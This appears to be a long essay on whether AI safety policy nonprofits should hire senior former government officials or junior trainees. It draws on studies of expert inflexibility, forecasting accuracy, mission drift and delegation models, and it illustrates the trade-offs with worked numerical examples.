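The work trainees learn fastest is also the easiest to hand to an AI system. AI can already write a passable brief in minutes, but a person still needs years to gain the trust of a committee's staff. If that pattern holds, trainees could lose the tasks that make them useful in their first year, leaving only work they won't be ready for until their third.

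Employers of researchers already see demand shifting towards senior people, and the review of talent constraints infers that they will need fewer and fewer juniors. A commenter under the Coefficient Giving post guessed that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. The commenter expected AI to outperform top experts in 2028, and would already spend less on attracting beginners.

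Others disagreed for two reasons. The first was that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it, and little comes from research. The commenter who had predicted that newcomers would fall behind conceded that this applies much less to policy and communications, but added that newcomers who can't contribute to research will find it harder to get mentors and opportunities. This is a bigger problem for governance fellowships that teach through research projects than for placements in Congress, where offices need someone to staff hearings anyway.

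The second reason was that AI helps newcomers catch up. A trainee can ask a model how a bill moves through a committee, get an answer in seconds, and ask follow-up questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. The commenters offered no measurements of this, though, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some of the skills most wanted in governance work are hard to acquire by reading. Learning from a model's explanations is also learning by reading, so it may not teach those skills well.

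Faster training raises the bar for the official, while AI taking over trainees' work lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools cut a trainee's ramp-up from two years to one. At T = 3, the bar rises from 1.8 to 2.5. If AI systems also take over half of what the trainee would have produced, and none of what the official does, she needs only 1.3 times the trainee's original output. If they take over a third instead, the bar is 1.7, close to where it started. So whether AI favours the official depends on how much of a junior policy job consists of writing, which varies a great deal between jobs.

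AI tools also make it harder to tell which newcomers are good. TechCongress asks applicants for a policy memo, and Khan reports that generative AI can help them brainstorm and edit it. The programme does not discourage this, but reminds applicants that everyone has access to the same models, which draw on the same information. When every applicant can submit a competent memo, an employer learns less from reading one and has to rely more on interviews, trial work or recommendations, the last of which favour people who already have contacts.

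It is less clear than it looks that the official gains from all this. With a good model, she could produce technical briefs without hiring an analyst, but she would need to notice when a brief was wrong, and a trainee who has spent two years reading about AI risk is better placed to do that. The commenter who worried about newcomers expected that much of the work would soon be managing AI agents, and that an AI system could replace any manager who lacked some minimum knowledge of AI safety. The official would lack that knowledge on her first day at the nonprofit.

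## Does long experience make people slower to adapt to advanced AI?

The official can learn the basics of how companies train and test AI models in a few weeks of reading. It would be harder to change her mind if eighteen years in Commerce and Defense had taught her to see advanced AI as one more product to license or buy. That would weaken the argument for hiring her, which assumes that an organisation can brief senior people quickly.

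Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, called this problem cognitive entrenchment, which he defined as a high level of stability in a person's "domain schemas", or mental models of how the parts of a subject fit together. With experience, these schemas become more detailed and accurate, but constant use makes them hard to change. They speed up familiar work, so an official who has read forty technology bills can quickly spot the clause the Treasury will object to. But she may also force a new problem into an old schema and overlook whatever doesn't fit.

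Suppose a committee asks a senior adviser how to keep a powerful AI model away from a hostile state. For most of her career, the answer to questions like this was an export licence, so she may suggest one here. A licence would stop a company from sending the model abroad, but it wouldn't stop a spy from copying the model off the company's computers. A security standard for those computers would be a better answer, but the others in the room might not point this out because a licence is a reasonable suggestion.

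Dane argued that experts can avoid entrenchment, because it depends on the task environment and on what people pay attention to, as well as on expertise. In his account, people whose field keeps changing have to keep revising their schemas, and people who also work on problems outside their field are less likely to get stuck. If he is right, eighteen years spent updating lists of restricted technologies would leave the official more flexible than eighteen years of running the same annual budget process. The theory is plausible, but *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* (Trinh, 2019) reported that nobody had yet tested either remedy or measured entrenchment inside organisations.

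### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Chess allows a cleaner test than policy work because ratings measure each player's strength. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed 34 strong players a position that White could win in five moves with the "smothered mate", a well-known trick, or in three with a less familiar sequence. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one piece moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. All of them now found the three-move win, so they had been capable of finding it the first time.

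In a second experiment, 36 other strong players had five minutes to find the best move in each of several positions. Bilalić and colleagues also gave weaker players the versions in which the familiar solution was blocked, to measure how much the familiar solution harmed performance in terms of playing strength. The table shows how many players found the better solution.

| Players | Familiar solution | Three-move win | Four other problems, average |
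|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | Available | 100% | 92%, with international masters |
| International masters | Available | 50% | 92%, with grandmasters |
| Masters | Available | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | Available | 0% | 35% |
| Club players, well above average | Blocked | 63% | 91% |
| Club players, somewhat above average | Blocked | 13% | 66% |
| Average club players | Blocked | 0% | 47% |

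The familiar solution lowered the strong players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. That is roughly the gap between a candidate master and an average club player, who would normally have no chance of winning a game against the candidate master. Most of the strongest players escaped the effect. In a third experiment, on long-term plans, the researchers tested twelve specialists in one line of play. In the previous problem, one feature of the position had ruled out a standard plan. The new problem kept that feature, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and all seven weaker players missed it.

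Most of the players thought of the right plan and rejected it. A Washington veteran could make the same mistake with a proposal that failed in 2023 because a committee chair opposed it. She might rule it out because he is still the chair, although he may have changed his mind since.

In the first two experiments, the players who failed searched for a better solution for about as long as the players who found it. Bilalić and colleagues think the strongest players succeeded because they knew more, so the unusual solution came to mind in time. If that is also true of policy, teaching the official more about AI will help more than telling her to keep an open mind.

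The samples are small, with only six grandmasters in the first experiment, and the researchers picked positions to set a trap. Chess also differs from the official's situation because its rules stay the same. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Changes to the game's deep structure troubled experts more than novices, but the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues give this study little weight because they consider bridge with new rules a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. But that makes the study more relevant to a move into AI policy. The official might lose more of her skill than a trainee would and still be the better lobbyist.

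Tax law is closer to the official's work. Trinh describes three experiments in which new rules interfered with experienced tax practitioners' reasoning and worsened their performance, while students on an introductory course learned the rules quickly and improved. This is a reason to expect the official to perform worst just after a major change in AI law, when the nonprofit may need her most.

### Why some experienced people adapt better

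Entrenchment alone doesn't explain why one person can adapt much better than another with an equally long career. Trinh looked to motives for an explanation. Some experts mainly want to show that they are competent, which makes mistakes and unfamiliar methods threatening. Others mainly want to learn, and people can want both. Trinh expected learning goals and humility, meaning an accurate view of one's own limits, to help experts stay flexible.

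The study surveyed 83 employees of a health organisation in the American Midwest, with an average of almost 19 years' work experience. It also asked their colleagues to rate them, but only 57 people had enough consistent ratings to include. Among those low in humility, concern with looking competent made experts less flexible. Among those who described themselves as humble, colleagues rated the more expert people as more flexible. Humility made a more consistent difference than learning goals did.

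This is weak support for hiring humble experts. Trinh tested 18 versions of the model and used 90% confidence intervals because the sample was small. Eighteen independent tests at that level would produce about two positive results on average even if there were no real effect. The colleagues' ratings of humility and adaptability also measured almost the same thing (their correlation was 0.91), so colleagues may have given high marks to people they liked.

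The more useful finding for an employer is that two measures of flexibility conflicted. People who rated themselves as more expert also rated themselves as more adaptable, but when they ranked four ways of learning in each of eight situations, they varied their approach less than others did. The difference was modest, and someone who uses the same method everywhere may have found a good one. Even so, the official's own view of how well she adapts to change is weak evidence for an employer.

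### When does experience produce good judgement?

Entrenchment is only a problem if the official learned something worth having. Chess players find out within a few moves whether they made a mistake, but officials may wait years. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) give two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to be predictable, and the professional must have had enough practice and feedback to learn its regularities. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

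The first condition is an environment regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen. The second is a chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units met both conditions, and some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock pickers don't meet them, because a share's price already reflects the public information that might have predicted how it would move.

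Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same category as share prices. Their main evidence is the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts for 20 years and counted how often their predictions came true. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that the experts averaged 12 years' experience in their field. On questions with three possible outcomes, they barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

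Swedroe reports in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs* that years of experience, experience in policy and access to classified information made no difference to the accuracy of experts' forecasts. The experts did beat a group of undergraduates, but Kahneman and Klein report that they were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They were also overconfident. Tetlock says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% confident an event would happen, it happened about 70% of the time.

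So the official's view of what AI will do to the world by 2031 probably deserves no more weight than a well-read trainee's. Tetlock did not test the ability to get a bill through a committee, so his findings are not evidence about whether she can do that.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an anonymous grantmaker who doubts that experience teaches people much about advocacy. Responding to critics who complain that people who fund AI policy have rarely done it themselves, the grantmaker argued that feedback in policy work is "weak and long", so even full-time advocates don't learn which of their actions worked or whether a policy makes a catastrophe less likely. As evidence, they pointed out that advocates often strongly disagree with one another about this. The paper notes that the grantmaker had entered grantmaking early in their own career.

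The grantmaker is probably right about the effects of laws. If a testing requirement passes in 2027 and no disaster follows, nobody will know whether the requirement was the reason. But much policy work gives feedback within days. A staffer who expects an amendment to get 13 votes in committee learns the actual count when the committee votes. Someone who sends a draft to an office with no authority over it soon gets it back. A lobbyist who asks for twenty meetings can count how many she gets and see which arguments lead to a second meeting. Over eighteen years, an official can get feedback like this hundreds of times, and procedures are fairly regular within one institution.

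Kahneman and Klein call being skilled at some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and think it is normal. Auditors, for instance, can be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements and very little on their long-term ones, so success in the short term can make them overconfident about the long term. An official who is almost always right about which bills will pass may come to trust her instincts about which ones will make AI safer. The nonprofit should therefore give her judgement a lot of weight when it plans how to pass a proposal, but ask her to defend her choice of proposal like anybody else.

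The grantmaker also recommended hiring young people with good values and giving them time to learn. If policy work can't teach a lobbyist what works, it probably can't teach a junior grantmaker either. The advice makes more sense if young hires will learn other things, such as how to judge an applicant, or if their values are the main reason to hire them.

### Are former officials too rigid?

In 2026, a public-health professional moving into AI safety wrote that several people had told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. She had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in federal, state and local government. The remarks came up in general conversations and in discussions of particular projects, but never about a specific job opening. She accepted that they might be true of some government workplaces but said they were not true of public health,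 where people constantly face new problems and have to act without enough information or money.

Her reply fits Dane's theory, in which a changing environment keeps schemas flexible. It is one person's account, and she has an interest in the answer, but the people she was answering seem to have offered no evidence. They may also be confusing the rules of a government office with the character of the people who work there. Officials may follow a slow procedure because a court will overturn their decisions if they don't. The nonprofit would be hiring her partly because she knows which rules have consequences like that.

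Someone who leaves a secure government job for a small nonprofit in a new field is also probably more adaptable than the colleagues who stayed. Some of what looks like rigidity may be disagreement, for example about how much catastrophic risk matters compared with other aims.

The official could be fairly rigid and still be worth hiring. Suppose she is three times as productive as a trainee on familiar problems and no better on new ones. At T = 3, where the bar was 1.8, she is worth hiring if up to about 60% of the work is new. If she is only half as productive as the trainee on new problems, the limit is a little under half. At T = 10, the bar is 2.6 and the two limits fall to about a fifth and a sixth, so rigidity is a stronger reason against hiring her when the window is long. But if the window is short because AI is advancing quickly, more of the work will probably be new, which reduces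 the benefit of the higher limits.

Trainees can be rigid too, because a few minutes of practice with one method can be enough to make people miss a simpler one. Bilalić and colleagues describe an experiment in which Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method. More than 80% then used that method on puzzles with a much simpler solution. When he gave them a puzzle that only the simpler method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the first five.

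The weaker chess players weren't more open-minded either. Bilalić and colleagues gave the smothered mate position to several players below candidate master, and none found the shorter win. On an easier problem that every strong player solved, fewer than half of the average players found the better move while the familiar one was available. All of them found it once the researchers blocked the familiar move.

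A trainee who has spent three months on a fellowship learning about one kind of AI regulation may therefore recommend it everywhere. The same could happen to people who formed their views about AI risk long before today's systems existed. Bilalić and colleagues quote the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's remark that the people behind fundamental inventions were almost always "very young or very new to the field". The official, who is very new to AI risk, may notice something odd in an argument that her colleagues have repeated for ten years, but she may also raise objections that they answered long ago.

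Young people may still be easier to persuade that AI risk matters, as Leong suggested, but that would not necessarily make them better at finding new solutions once they join the cause.

### Testing adaptability before hiring

The length of someone's career doesn't show how adaptable they are, so an employer has to test for it, and the chess experiments suggest how. The nonprofit could give the official the problem about keeping a model from a hostile state and ask for the best policy. If she proposes only an export licence, it could then give her a version in which Congress has ruled out licences. If she now suggests a security standard, she already knew the better solution, but the familiar one kept her from thinking of it. If she doesn't, she lacks knowledge, which a few weeks of reading might fix.

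One pair of problems would reveal little about a person, because even very strong chess players missed some solutions. Four or five pairs would be better, and the nonprofit should try them on its own staff first, because people are bad at guessing how hard such problems are. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve chess experts both solutions to the smothered mate position. The experts predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% and 0% did. This method measured the effect well in chess, but there seems to be no evidence that it predicts success in a policy job.

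A prediction test would be easier to score. The nonprofit could ask the official for twenty predictions about the next month in Congress, each of which she is 90% sure of. Someone who judges her own certainty well should get about 18 right and, if the events are unrelated, would get 14 or fewer only about 1% of the time. An expert as overconfident as Tetlock's would get about 14. The official could pass by choosing very safe predictions, so the nonprofit should write the questions and let her state how sure she is of each answer. The same test would show whether a trainee's confidence about Congress is justified.

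Tetlock's results also suggest looking at how people reason. The better forecasters were "foxes", who draw on many small ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. An interviewer could ask the official to argue against a policy she has supported for years. Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise, the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and spend two minutes writing down why. It should work because people think of more criticisms when told that the failure is certain. As a hiring test, it would show whether she can criticise her own plan, but Kahneman and Klein propose it for improving decisions, not for choosing staff.

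Interviews alone are a poor way to judge any of this. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training with field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate well, but their later results at the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein also cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists people who select staff among the professionals whose experience doesn't make them good judges.

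A fixed scoring sheet would probably help. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' overall judgements with predictions made by a formula or rule. The formula or rule was clearly better in about half of the studies, and the experts were better in only eight. A nonprofit hiring one official doesn't have enough past cases to build a proper formula, but it can choose its criteria beforehand and score every candidate on them.

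*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that even the best candidate assessments correlate only moderately with job performance. A paid trial of a few weeks gives the employer more evidence, especially if something important changes halfway through. On the tenth day, for example, the nonprofit could tell the official that a company has released a model that makes her draft proposal unworkable, and see how much of the draft she is willing to discard. The trainees could do the same exercise, since the nonprofit may be wrong about who will find it hardest to start again.

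## Do senior recruits keep catastrophic risk at the top of their priorities?

An official who adapts quickly to AI policy may still pursue an aim her employer did not intend. She could take the nonprofit's job in good faith, do it well by her own standards and spend three years on export controls aimed at China, while nobody works on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

The worry that senior recruits won't keep catastrophic risk at the top of their priorities comes mostly from people who hire. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes the remark that employers mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". That remark was anecdotal and concerned operations jobs, but the reviewer later writes that the trade-off between experience and shared values seems to exist in most types of jobs. She gives no figures for either claim.

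The anonymous grantmaker who recommended hiring young people and letting them learn had reasons besides doubts about advocacy experience. Few people have all the traits grantmaking needs, so funders usually have to choose between an inexperienced person who shares their aims and an experienced outsider, who "does not always turn out to be a good choice". The grantmaker thought that shared values and initiative matter a great deal and don't depend on experience. Experienced people who already share the aims would usually have to give up more important work to become grantmakers.

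That advice depends on having time to learn. The review also cites 80,000 Hours, which suggests that a future AI safety grantmaker could first do technical safety work and then rise into management at an AI company. That route might produce people with both experience and commitment, but it would probably take too long to fit within a five-year window.

Some senior people clearly care about catastrophic risk. In the 2026 interviews, 18 experienced professionals described trying to move into AI safety, and at least three of them had left stable, well-paid jobs to try, while supporting families. But these professionals had sought out the field themselves, unlike the former deputy assistant secretary, and an employer in a hurry will probably approach many people like her.

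### How different can her aims be?

Political scientists model a similar problem, in which a legislature delegates decisions to officials who know more than it does but have different goals. A simple version of this model fits the nonprofit's choice.

Put AI policy on a line. At 0 is the law the nonprofit wants, and at 1 is the law that someone who cared only about competing with China would write. Whoever gets the job aims at her own preferred point, and the gap g is the distance from that point to 0. Because nobody is perfectly skilled, the result misses the point she aimed at by some amount m, which averages zero over many attempts. Suppose the nonprofit's loss is the square of the distance between the result and 0, so a result twice as far away is four times as bad. The loss is then (g + m)², or g² + 2gm + m². On average the middle term disappears, which leaves

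average loss = gap² + error

where the error is the average of m².

A hire's loss is the square of her gap from the nonprofit's aims, plus her error. With invented numbers, a junior who nearly shares those aims has a gap of 0.1 and an error of 0.6, so her loss is 0.61. The official is more skilled, with an error of 0.2, so she is the better hire if her squared gap is below 0.41, which means a gap below about 0.64. She could be nearly two-thirds of the way to caring only about China and still be the better hire.

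That result depends on the junior being very unskilled. An error of 0.6 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.77, which is more than three-quarters of the distance between the two laws. The table shows how much the limit changes under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Largest gap at which the official is better |
|---|---|
| None | 0.64 |
| Loss grows with distance, not its square (bell-curve misses) | 0.58 |
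| Official's error is 0.4, because AI is new to her | 0.46 |
| Junior's error is 0.3, after some training | 0.33 |
| Result is the average of four separate decisions | 0.33 |

In the fourth row, training halves the junior's error, so the nonprofit can tolerate only about half as large a gap between its aims and the senior person's. If timelines are too short for training to help, an employer can accept a senior person whose aims are quite different from its own, but if they are long, it should require a much closer match.

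In the last row, random mistakes partly cancel out over several decisions, while a difference in aims pushes every decision the same way. The mistakes cancel out only if they are independent, so they wouldn't for a trainee who makes the same mistake all four times, such as lobbying the wrong office.

Under what political scientists call the ally principle, an employer choosing between equally skilled candidates should pick the one whose aims are closer to its own. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, explains that the principle can fail when candidates differ in ability, as does earlier work such as *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004). The evidence from legislatures is mixed. Researchers have no good measure of an agency's aims, so they check whether lawmakers delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo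 cites a study of major federal laws since the Second World War that found they do, and another of a state-run welfare programme that found no connection. The model is useful for thinking about the trade-off between ability and shared aims, but it can't predict how a particular hire will turn out.

It also assumes both candidates have the same power to move policy. If nobody reads the junior's memo, the law stays as it was, whatever she wanted. The official is more likely to change policy, including in the wrong direction.

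Her gap may also vary by issue. Someone who wants to stay ahead of China and someone who fears a disaster can both support a strict security standard that stops spies from copying AI models, but they would probably disagree about a deal with China to slow AI development. If timelines are short, whether to slow down may be one of the most important decisions made in that time, so the official's aims might matter most when the case for hiring her quickly is strongest.

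### Why experts tend to have causes of their own

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) gives employers a reason to doubt that many career officials are neutral professionals who would lobby for any aim with equal skill. In its model, learning how an agency works takes effort and is worth much less in other jobs, and private employers pay more than the government. Officials who don't care about policy ("slackers") therefore never make the effort, and they leave. Officials who do care ("zealots") become experts if the legislature lets them shape policy in return and they expect to keep their jobs long enough to use what they learn. The legislature therefore has to choose between having experts who pursue their own aims and having no experts.

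If that is right, the official's eighteen years in Commerce and Defense are evidence that they care about something those departments do, which probably isn't catastrophic risk from AI. But real officials also stay for their pensions and job security, which weakens the evidence, because someone who stayed for those reasons may have no strong aims at all.

The model also implies that a legislature that paid more than private employers would keep the slackers as well as the zealots. Similarly, a nonprofit that matches a company's $400,000 offer learns little about the official's motives. If she accepts $200,000 instead, she must value something else about the job. That might be the mission, or it might be a convenient place to wait for her party to win an election.

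### How an organisation drifts

Mission drift occurs when other aims gradually replace an organisation's founding aim. It can happen without anyone deciding on it, and the official's contacts are a likely starting point. Her old colleagues work on export controls, so they ask her about export controls, and she answers because she wants them to keep calling. The lobbyists in Bertrand and colleagues' data likewise followed their politicians to new subjects. The contacts that justify the official's salary could therefore shift the nonprofit's agenda towards their own concerns.

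Vocabulary can drift too. Suppose she takes a brief on losing control of AI systems to a committee that cares about competition, and gets the meeting by calling it a brief on American leadership in secure AI. The committee likes the part about security and ignores the rest, so her next brief leaves the rest out. Each choice is reasonable. The drift is also hard to see from outside, because a good negotiator may drop the same clause from a bill as someone who has stopped caring, and the review lists the ability to accept partial wins among the strategic skills that governance work needs.

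A senior recruit's later hires can make a shift in an organization's priorities permanent. Suppose a nonprofit has five staff, each with a gap of 0.1 between their priorities and its mission, and hires an official with a gap of 0.6. She then recruits three former colleagues with the same gap as hers. The average gap rises from 0.1 to 0.32, although the board may have discussed the mission only when it hired her.

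Funding also affects what an organisation works on. The review estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and says that constraints on its positioning keep it from funding whole groups of projects. A nonprofit that depends on it has a reason to avoid those projects, whoever it hires. Hiring a well-connected official might bring in new donors and reduce that dependence, but a donor from the defence industry would have its own interests too.

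A senior official's next job may affect her priorities as much as her last one. If she hopes to join an AI company in two years, she has a reason not to support a rule the company opposes. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) model how public agencies can use pay and promotion rules to identify and keep committed staff. They find that the right rules depend heavily on how much the staff's expertise is worth to private employers. The moves by Dean Ball and Mariano-Florentino Cuellar suggest that AI policy expertise is worth a lot to them. Trainees face the same temptation, if the safety leader who likened most fellowships to internships at AI companies is right.

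These mechanisms are plausible, but they don't show how often drift happens or how much of it comes from senior recruits. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010) compared two Bolivian banks that make small commercial loans, Banco Solidario and Los Andes. Such banks have to combine different ideas of their purpose, and one can push out the other. The study found that a common identity helps prevent staff from splitting into rival groups, and that hiring and training policies are crucial early ways to build one, although they only partly reduce the tension. This supports the worry about who gets hired first, but the study covers only two lenders, and a lobbying group doesn't face a lender's pressure to profit from its loans.

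The changes at the US government's AI testing centre are a poor example of drift through recruitment, because the Trump administration imposed them. An organisation can lose its aim this way even if all its committed staff stay.

### Is disagreement always a problem?

The model measures every loss from the nonprofit's own aim, as if that aim were correct. Suppose the best law is actually at 0.3, because the nonprofit has underrated some ordinary concern. The loss is then 0.29 for an official at 0.6 and 0.64 for the junior. If the best law is at −0.3 instead, because the nonprofit isn't worried enough, the official's loss is 1.01 and the junior's is 0.76. When both cases are equally likely, the averages are 0.65 and 0.70, and the official's advantage is the same 0.05 as in the original example. Doubt about your own aims therefore doesn't justify hiring someone who disagrees unless you also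 have a reason to think that you are wrong in her direction.

Disagreement about facts can be useful in another way. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision-maker and an adviser who want the same things but have different opinions about the facts. The difference gives the adviser more reason to look for evidence, but also more reason to report it selectively. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees somewhat. This would apply to an official who wants to prevent an AI disaster as much as her colleagues do but thinks one is less likely, not to an official who cares less about preventing it. The decision-maker also has to keep the final say, because delegating the decision can reduce the adviser's effort. So the argument supports hiring a sceptical official as the director's adviser, but not as the director.

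Committed juniors can also leave or change their minds. Even if MATS is right that 80% of its earlier alumni stayed in the field, the share across all similar fellowships is, according to the review, probably no higher and may be lower for short or remote ones. In Gailmard and Patty's model, committed experts are also more likely to leave when they expect a committed person to replace them, since the work will get done anyway. In a field full of dedicated people, any one of them might therefore be harder to keep in a poorly paid job. But when a junior leaves, the nonprofit loses the training it gave her, while a senior person who stays but stops prioritising catastrophic risk can change what the whole organisation does.

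A 24-year-old's views are probably also less settled than those of someone with eighteen years in government. Suppose the junior's gap is 0.1 on average but could easily move 0.4 in either direction by the time her work matters. Her average squared gap then rises from 0.01 to 0.17, which raises her loss from 0.61 to 0.77. The official would then be the better hire as long as the official's own gap is no more than 0.75.

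But the nonprofit may know just as little about the official, whom it has only just met. If its best guess is a gap of 0.5, with the same uncertainty of 0.4, her expected loss is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.61, the same as the junior's in the original example. If the nonprofit knew that her gap was 0.5, her expected loss would be only 0.45. Uncertainty about a person's aims adds to the expected loss just as a lack of skill does, so good tests of commitment are valuable.

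Many existing tests of a candidate's priorities are poor because they measure familiarity with the AI safety community. A student can pass after a year in a university group without caring much about the subject, while an official who has worried about AI for years may fail. Candidates also learn to give the signals employers expect. One career-changer described trying different accounts of the same experience, depending on whether an employer seemed to prefer commitment or competence.

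The nonprofit would learn more by asking candidates to choose between aims. It could describe a bill with three provisions: money for American chip factories, a duty to report dangerous test results, and a power for regulators to stop a company from training a model. It could then ask which provision the candidate would give up first and what she would want in return. Someone who gave up the power to halt training in exchange for a stronger reporting duty might be a good negotiator who shares the nonprofit's aims, but someone who gave it up to save the chip money probably doesn't share them. Trainees should answer the same question, because some of them may have learned the vocabulary without thinking about the trade-offs.

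### Keeping the gap small after hiring

An employer can also limit the damage from a difference in aims, most easily by choosing the recruit's work carefully. According to the review, AI safety organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while jobs such as programme management need someone who understands it. Similarly, the nonprofit could hire the official to get one security standard into one bill, a goal she might support for her own reasons, and leave others to set priorities. She would then have little control over the agenda or later hires.

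But a narrow role will put off some of the best candidates. In Gailmard and Patty's model, freedom to shape policy works as a substitute for money, and only people who care about policy value it. An official who used to run an office may refuse a job with no say over strategy, or accept it only for a higher salary. The remaining candidates may be those who don't much mind what they work on.

A written mandate leaves more freedom. Laussel and Long (2019) model voters who write a constitution without knowing a future politician's preferences or the circumstances she will face. The voters do best by setting a floor and a cap on policy and letting her choose anything in between. For the nonprofit, the floor might be that its recruit never supports a bill that cancels state testing rules without putting a federal test in their place, and the cap that she never calls for an end to all AI research.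 The model also implies that the range should be wider when circumstances are less predictable, so if timelines are short and AI is advancing quickly, the mandate has to be looser and gives less protection.

A mandate also can't prevent the official from neglecting catastrophic risk. She could respect every limit and still spend all her time on export controls. The nonprofit could agree with her on what share of her meetings should concern catastrophic risk, then compare that figure with her calendar every few months.

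Supervision by a committed director or board can catch what a mandate misses, but it takes time. In Jo's model, a subordinate drafts a policy and a boss can change it with some effort. Suppose the director is at 0, where the nonprofit's founders were, and rewrites a draft only if it is more than 0.3 away. An official who wants 0.7 will learn to write drafts at 0.3, and the director will accept them. The organisation has then drifted by 0.3 even though the director's views haven't changed. Jo shows that whoever appoints the boss can do better by choosing someone whose views lean slightly away from the subordinate's. In this example, a director at −0.3 would bring the result back to 0.

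Even the imperfect supervision cuts the official's gap from 0.7 to 0.3 and her loss from 0.69 to 0.29, less than half of the junior's loss. But Jo assumes that the boss knows as much as the subordinate. The nonprofit wants the official because she understands Congress better than the director does, so the director may not notice that a harmless-looking amendment has removed the part that mattered. A board that meets four times a year would notice even less, and should probably focus on approving the official's hires and any change to the written aims.

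A paid trial lets the nonprofit learn about the gap before it commits itself. Suppose half of the suitable officials have a gap of 0.3 and half a gap of 0.9. Hiring one without a trial gives an average loss of 0.65, slightly worse than the junior's 0.61. If a trial always identified an official's type correctly, the nonprofit could keep the first type and hire a junior instead of the second, for an average loss of 0.45. A trial that was right 80% of the time would still lower the average to 0.52. The trial should include at least one decision on which the aims conflict, since an official who only works on a security standard will look committed whether their gap is small or large.

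Too many short contracts would defeat the purpose, though. Gailmard and Patty find that officials put more effort into becoming experts when their jobs are more secure, and someone on six-month contracts has little reason to study how companies test AI models. The legislature in their model gives new officials no more freedom than experienced ones, and usually less, because some newcomers never become experts. The nonprofit could copy this by starting a new hire with a three-month trial on one bill, then offering a contract for the rest of the window and gradually giving them a larger say in what the organisation works on.

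## How do organisations combine senior leaders with junior staff?

An employer with money for several posts can use mixed staffing, which deliberately pairs a few senior people with a larger number of junior ones. A senior official can take the trainees' work to people able to act on it, and the trainees can tell her when a proposal makes no technical sense. The main difficulty is that junior staff take up senior people's time, which is already the field's scarcest resource.

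### What a supervised junior has to produce

Suppose a senior person produces 3 units of useful work a year, costs three times as much as a junior, and spends a tenth of her week on each junior she supervises. Supervising each junior then reduces her own output by 0.3 units. If the junior produces j units, the team gains j − 0.3. The same money would pay for a third of another senior person's time, which would add 1 unit. Hiring another junior is therefore the better use of the money only if j is more than 1.3.

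If the employer can't find another senior person to hire, the junior only has to make up for the lost supervision time, so the required output falls to 0.3 units a year. A trainee who produces 0.8 units a year is therefore worth hiring only when well-connected former officials aren't available.

These figures assume that the junior is useful from the first day. In practice, supervision starts immediately and useful work comes later, so the junior has to produce more to justify the supervision when the window is short. The table applies the earlier formula to a new senior hire who takes six months to become useful and to an existing senior person who supervises from the first day.

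| What a junior must produce a year | T = 10 | T = 3 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another senior is available, junior needs 2 years | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Another senior is available, junior needs 1 year | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| No other senior is available, junior needs 2 years | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| No other senior is available, junior needs 1 year | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

At T = 1.5, a trainee who needs two years has to end up more than a third as productive as the senior person to make up for the time that person spends training them. An organisation that expects a window that short should probably stop taking on beginners, even if it can't find anyone senior.

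The calculation treats the two kinds of work as separate, which undervalues trainees when the senior person is new to AI. If a well-read trainee's explanations make the senior person 20% more productive, she gains 0.6 units and loses 0.3 to supervision. With another senior person available and no delays, the bar for that first trainee is then 0.7 instead of 1.3. A second trainee would explain mostly the same things, so the gain shrinks quickly as trainees are added.

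### Principals and drafters

In a typical think tank, a senior researcher picks a question, a junior one collects the evidence and writes a draft, and the senior one corrects it and takes the result to officials. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has roughly the mix of staff this requires. Its *Our Team* page listed 49 people in July 2026, plus seven non-resident or affiliated ones. Nine of the 49 are research directors, senior fellows or lead analysts, and 20 are research fellows or analysts, about two juniors for each senior. The others are mostly engineers, data scientists, and communications and operations staff.

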